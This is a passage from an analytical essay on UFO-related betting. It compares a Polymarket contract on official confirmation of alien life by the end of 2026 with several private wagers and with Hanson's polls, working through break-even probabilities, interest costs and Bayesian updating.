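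Trump's later remarks came close to settling the question but did not. In November he told a story about Air Force pilots who described a round object flying three times as fast as an F-22 fighter. *Trump says Air Force pilots described a round UFO* (Wehner, 2026) reports that he called the pilots "the real deal" and himself "not too much of a believer". *Area 51 Secrets?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that he had neither heard of nor seen evidence for a secret UFO programme. Trump enjoys the subject enough that he could say something careless, but these comments make the first route look even less likely.

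### What a price of 7 cents includes

The market price is more than ten times the estimate from the steps. Part of the gap could be a real difference of opinion about careless statements. Traders could arrive at about 7% without thinking that any UFO is an alien craft, if they see about a one in three chance that an official says something that sounds like a confirmation and a 20% chance that such a statement counts.

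The wording "life or technology" would also allow a "yes" for a fossil microbe, if NASA were sure of it. A trader who is optimistic about finding life on Mars may therefore buy the contract for reasons unrelated to UFOs.

Some buyers are betting on a rise in the contract's price, not on a confirmation. DeFi Rate points out that someone who bought at 17 cents before Trump's February announcement could have sold at 28 cents soon afterwards, for a 65% profit. A trader who expects another exciting headline can reasonably pay 7 cents for a contract they think will be worthless, as long as they sell in time.

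The favorite-longshot bias probably contributes too, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found an average error of 0.23 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between 0.6% and 7% unless the error is far larger for alien contracts.

Tied-up money could explain a price of about 1 cent for an impossible event, but not 7 cents. At 4% interest a year, holding "no" for 88 days costs a trader a little under 1% in lost interest. Someone who bought "no" at 94 cents on 4 October and turned out to be right would make 6.4% in 88 days, or about 29% a year, which is an excellent return for anyone who believes the 0.6% estimate.

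The price is worth taking seriously because traders had put $30.4 million through the December contract on the international site by early June. If "no" was such a bargain, many people passed it up. Perhaps they had better uses for their money, or worried that they would lose a dispute over the word "definitively". They may also have known more about how officials talk. A forecaster who started at 0.6% could reasonably move up to 1% or 2%, mainly by raising the chance of the third route, but the price gives them almost no reason to change their mind about alien craft.

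### Bets between individuals

In June 2023 someone using the name RatsWrongAboutUAP offered members of the forum LessWrong a bet on UFOs. RatsWrongAboutUAP would pay each sceptic a stake at once, which the sceptic would keep. If, within five years, the forum's members came to think that some UFOs probably had an extraordinary cause, such as aliens, time travellers or the remains of an ancient civilisation, the sceptic would pay back many times the stake. RatsWrongAboutUAP paid $4,864 to nine people, several at odds of 50 to 1, and then asked for at least 150 to 1.

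Yudkowsky accepted those odds in July 2023, putting up $150,000 against $1,000. He limited the bet to UFOs people had spotted before 19 July 2023, to exclude later objects built by, for instance, a secret AI project.

At 150 to 1, a bet breaks even at a probability of 1/151, or about 0.66%. But the believer pays up front. If interest is 5% a year and the believer collects any winnings only at the end of the five years, the break-even probability rises to about 0.85%. If there is also a 20% chance that the sceptic can't or won't pay, it rises to about 1.1%.

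Yudkowsky's bet shows that he thought his chance of losing was below 0.66%, but not how far below. Another person who bet $200 at about the same time took odds of 50 to 1, which break even at about 2%, but gave an extraordinary explanation a probability of 0.005%, about 400 times lower. Sceptics have little reason to offer the longest odds they would accept when a believer will accept shorter ones.

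Large payouts can also put off people who are nearly certain. When a second believer later offered a similar bet, one commenter explained the lack of takers by saying that losing $150,000 might ruin someone who owns that much, while winning $1,000 would hardly matter to them. The commenter suggested that both sides stake $1,000 and use a random number to decide whether the loser pays, which would keep the odds long without risking a fortune. The believer would accept 75 to 1 from sceptics who locked up their money, but a critic called locking up $75,000 for three years to win $1,000 a terrible deal even at 99.9% confidence. The return would be 1.3% over the three years, less than an ordinary savings account might pay.

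Friends can bet at much longer odds because they trust each other. In 2021 Hanson paid his friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan $10. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth during their lifetimes, he owes Hanson $10,000, plus 5% for each year after 2021 (Econlib, 2021). The 5% roughly makes up for the wait, so the bet breaks even if the chance of Caplan becoming convinced is about 0.1%.

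Shermer's $1,000 wager is with Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist who has advised the White House on UFO records and argued for taking alien technology seriously. IBTimes UK gives two descriptions of what must be confirmed. One is extraterrestrial intelligence, and the other is "extraterrestrial visitation, technology or biological life". Under the second, Shermer could lose the bet even if the only life confirmed were microbial.

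| Bet | Deadline | What the believer needs | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, "yes" at 7 cents | 31 December 2026 | An official or agency states that alien life or technology exists | 7% |
| Yudkowsky's | July 2028 | A sighting from before 19 July 2023 probably had an extraordinary cause | 0.66% |
| Hanson and Caplan's | None, but it ends if either dies | Caplan becomes convinced that aliens have visited | 0.1% |
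| Shermer and Loeb's | 31 December 2030 | NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society confirm it | 50%, if the stakes are equal |

The break-even points range from 0.1% to 50%, but the people involved don't necessarily disagree by a factor of 500. If Loeb also staked $1,000, we can infer from the bet only that Shermer thinks confirmation by 2030 is less likely than not. The formula that gave 0.3% for the December question gives about 5% for the period up to the end of 2030, again counting from 1947.

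### Hanson's polls

A poll can ask people for a probability directly. In *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, Hanson reports polls on the social network X about whether at least one UFO sighting in the last century was really as incredible as it seemed and didn't come from any human power of the time. The median answer, from a curve fitted to the responses, was about 0.0013%, or one in 77,000. Hanson's own estimate is above 1%, nearly 800 times higher. (The poll's wording covers more than aliens, since a time machine would also qualify.)

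The median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Hanson says his estimate puts him in the top fifth of respondents. If about a fifth of them gave 1% or more, the average answer must be at least 0.2%, more than 150 times the median. The average depends almost entirely on the highest answers, and the median would be the same however high those were, so neither figure is the group's "real" opinion.

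The choice matters if someone uses the probability to decide how much to spend. Respondents thought that, if such a sighting were known to be real, the world should spend about 1% of its income on studying UFOs, or $1.2 trillion a year. Multiplying this by the median probability gives about $15 million a year, while Hanson's 1% gives $12 billion, which he thinks makes sense.

Hanson supports his estimate with bookmakers' odds of 20 to 1 and 100 to 1 on the discovery of alien life within a year, 100 to 1 on finding aliens within a decade, and a 150 to 1 bet between individuals. He finds these odds much closer to 1% than to one in 100,000. But bookmakers' odds are poor estimates of probability here. Odds of 20 to 1 for one year imply almost 5%, while 100 to 1 for ten years implies only 1%, and a discovery can't be less likely within ten years than within the first of them, though the wording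 of the bets may differ a little. A commenter on Hanson's post suggests that bookmakers choose odds long enough to attract alien enthusiasts but short enough to avoid a huge payout. Another says that many betting markets have trouble going much below 1%. And as the LessWrong bets show, a sceptic who accepts a bet at 150 to 1 may think the probability is far lower than those odds imply.

### True, or confirmed in time

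All but one of these bets are about whether somebody will be convinced or make an announcement by a deadline, so they can be very misleading about how likely the UFO hypothesis is. In the estimate from the steps, a credence of one in a billion in the hypothesis gives a 0.600% chance that the December question resolves yes, and a credence of 1% gives 0.605%. A credence of 50% gives only 0.85%, so even someone who thinks the hypothesis is as likely as not should refuse to pay 7 cents for "yes".

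A convinced believer can therefore bet on "no", and a complete sceptic can bet on "yes" if they expect a president to say something foolish. One LessWrong member answered the two questions differently, giving one of the extraordinary explanations a probability above 0.5% but thinking it much less likely that significant evidence for it would appear within five years.

A bet on what people will believe can also be more likely to pay out than the hypothesis is to be true, because people can be fooled. The Reflection Principle limits this gap, since it holds that today's credence should equal the probability-weighted average of possible later ones. If someone's credence is 0.5% now, the chance that it reaches 50% can't be more than 1%, because a 1% chance of 50% already makes up the whole 0.5%. Such a bet could therefore be up to twice as likely to pay out as the hypothesis is to be true.

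Even the claims about visitors need separate probabilities. In a comment on the bet with Caplan, the economist Scott Sumner put the chance of intelligent life visiting Earth at 1 in 100, and the chance that the UFOs people see are its spacecraft at 1 in 1,000. Most of the difference would come from the possibility that visitors stay hidden.

The result of the December question will be nearly as uninformative about the UFO hypothesis as its price. On the guesses above, the chance of a "yes" is 1.1% if the hypothesis is true and 0.6% if it is false, which gives a Bayes factor of about 1.8. Someone with a credence of 1% in the hypothesis who heard only that the market had settled as "yes" should raise it to about 1.8%. They would then need to find out what the official had said and what evidence there was for it.
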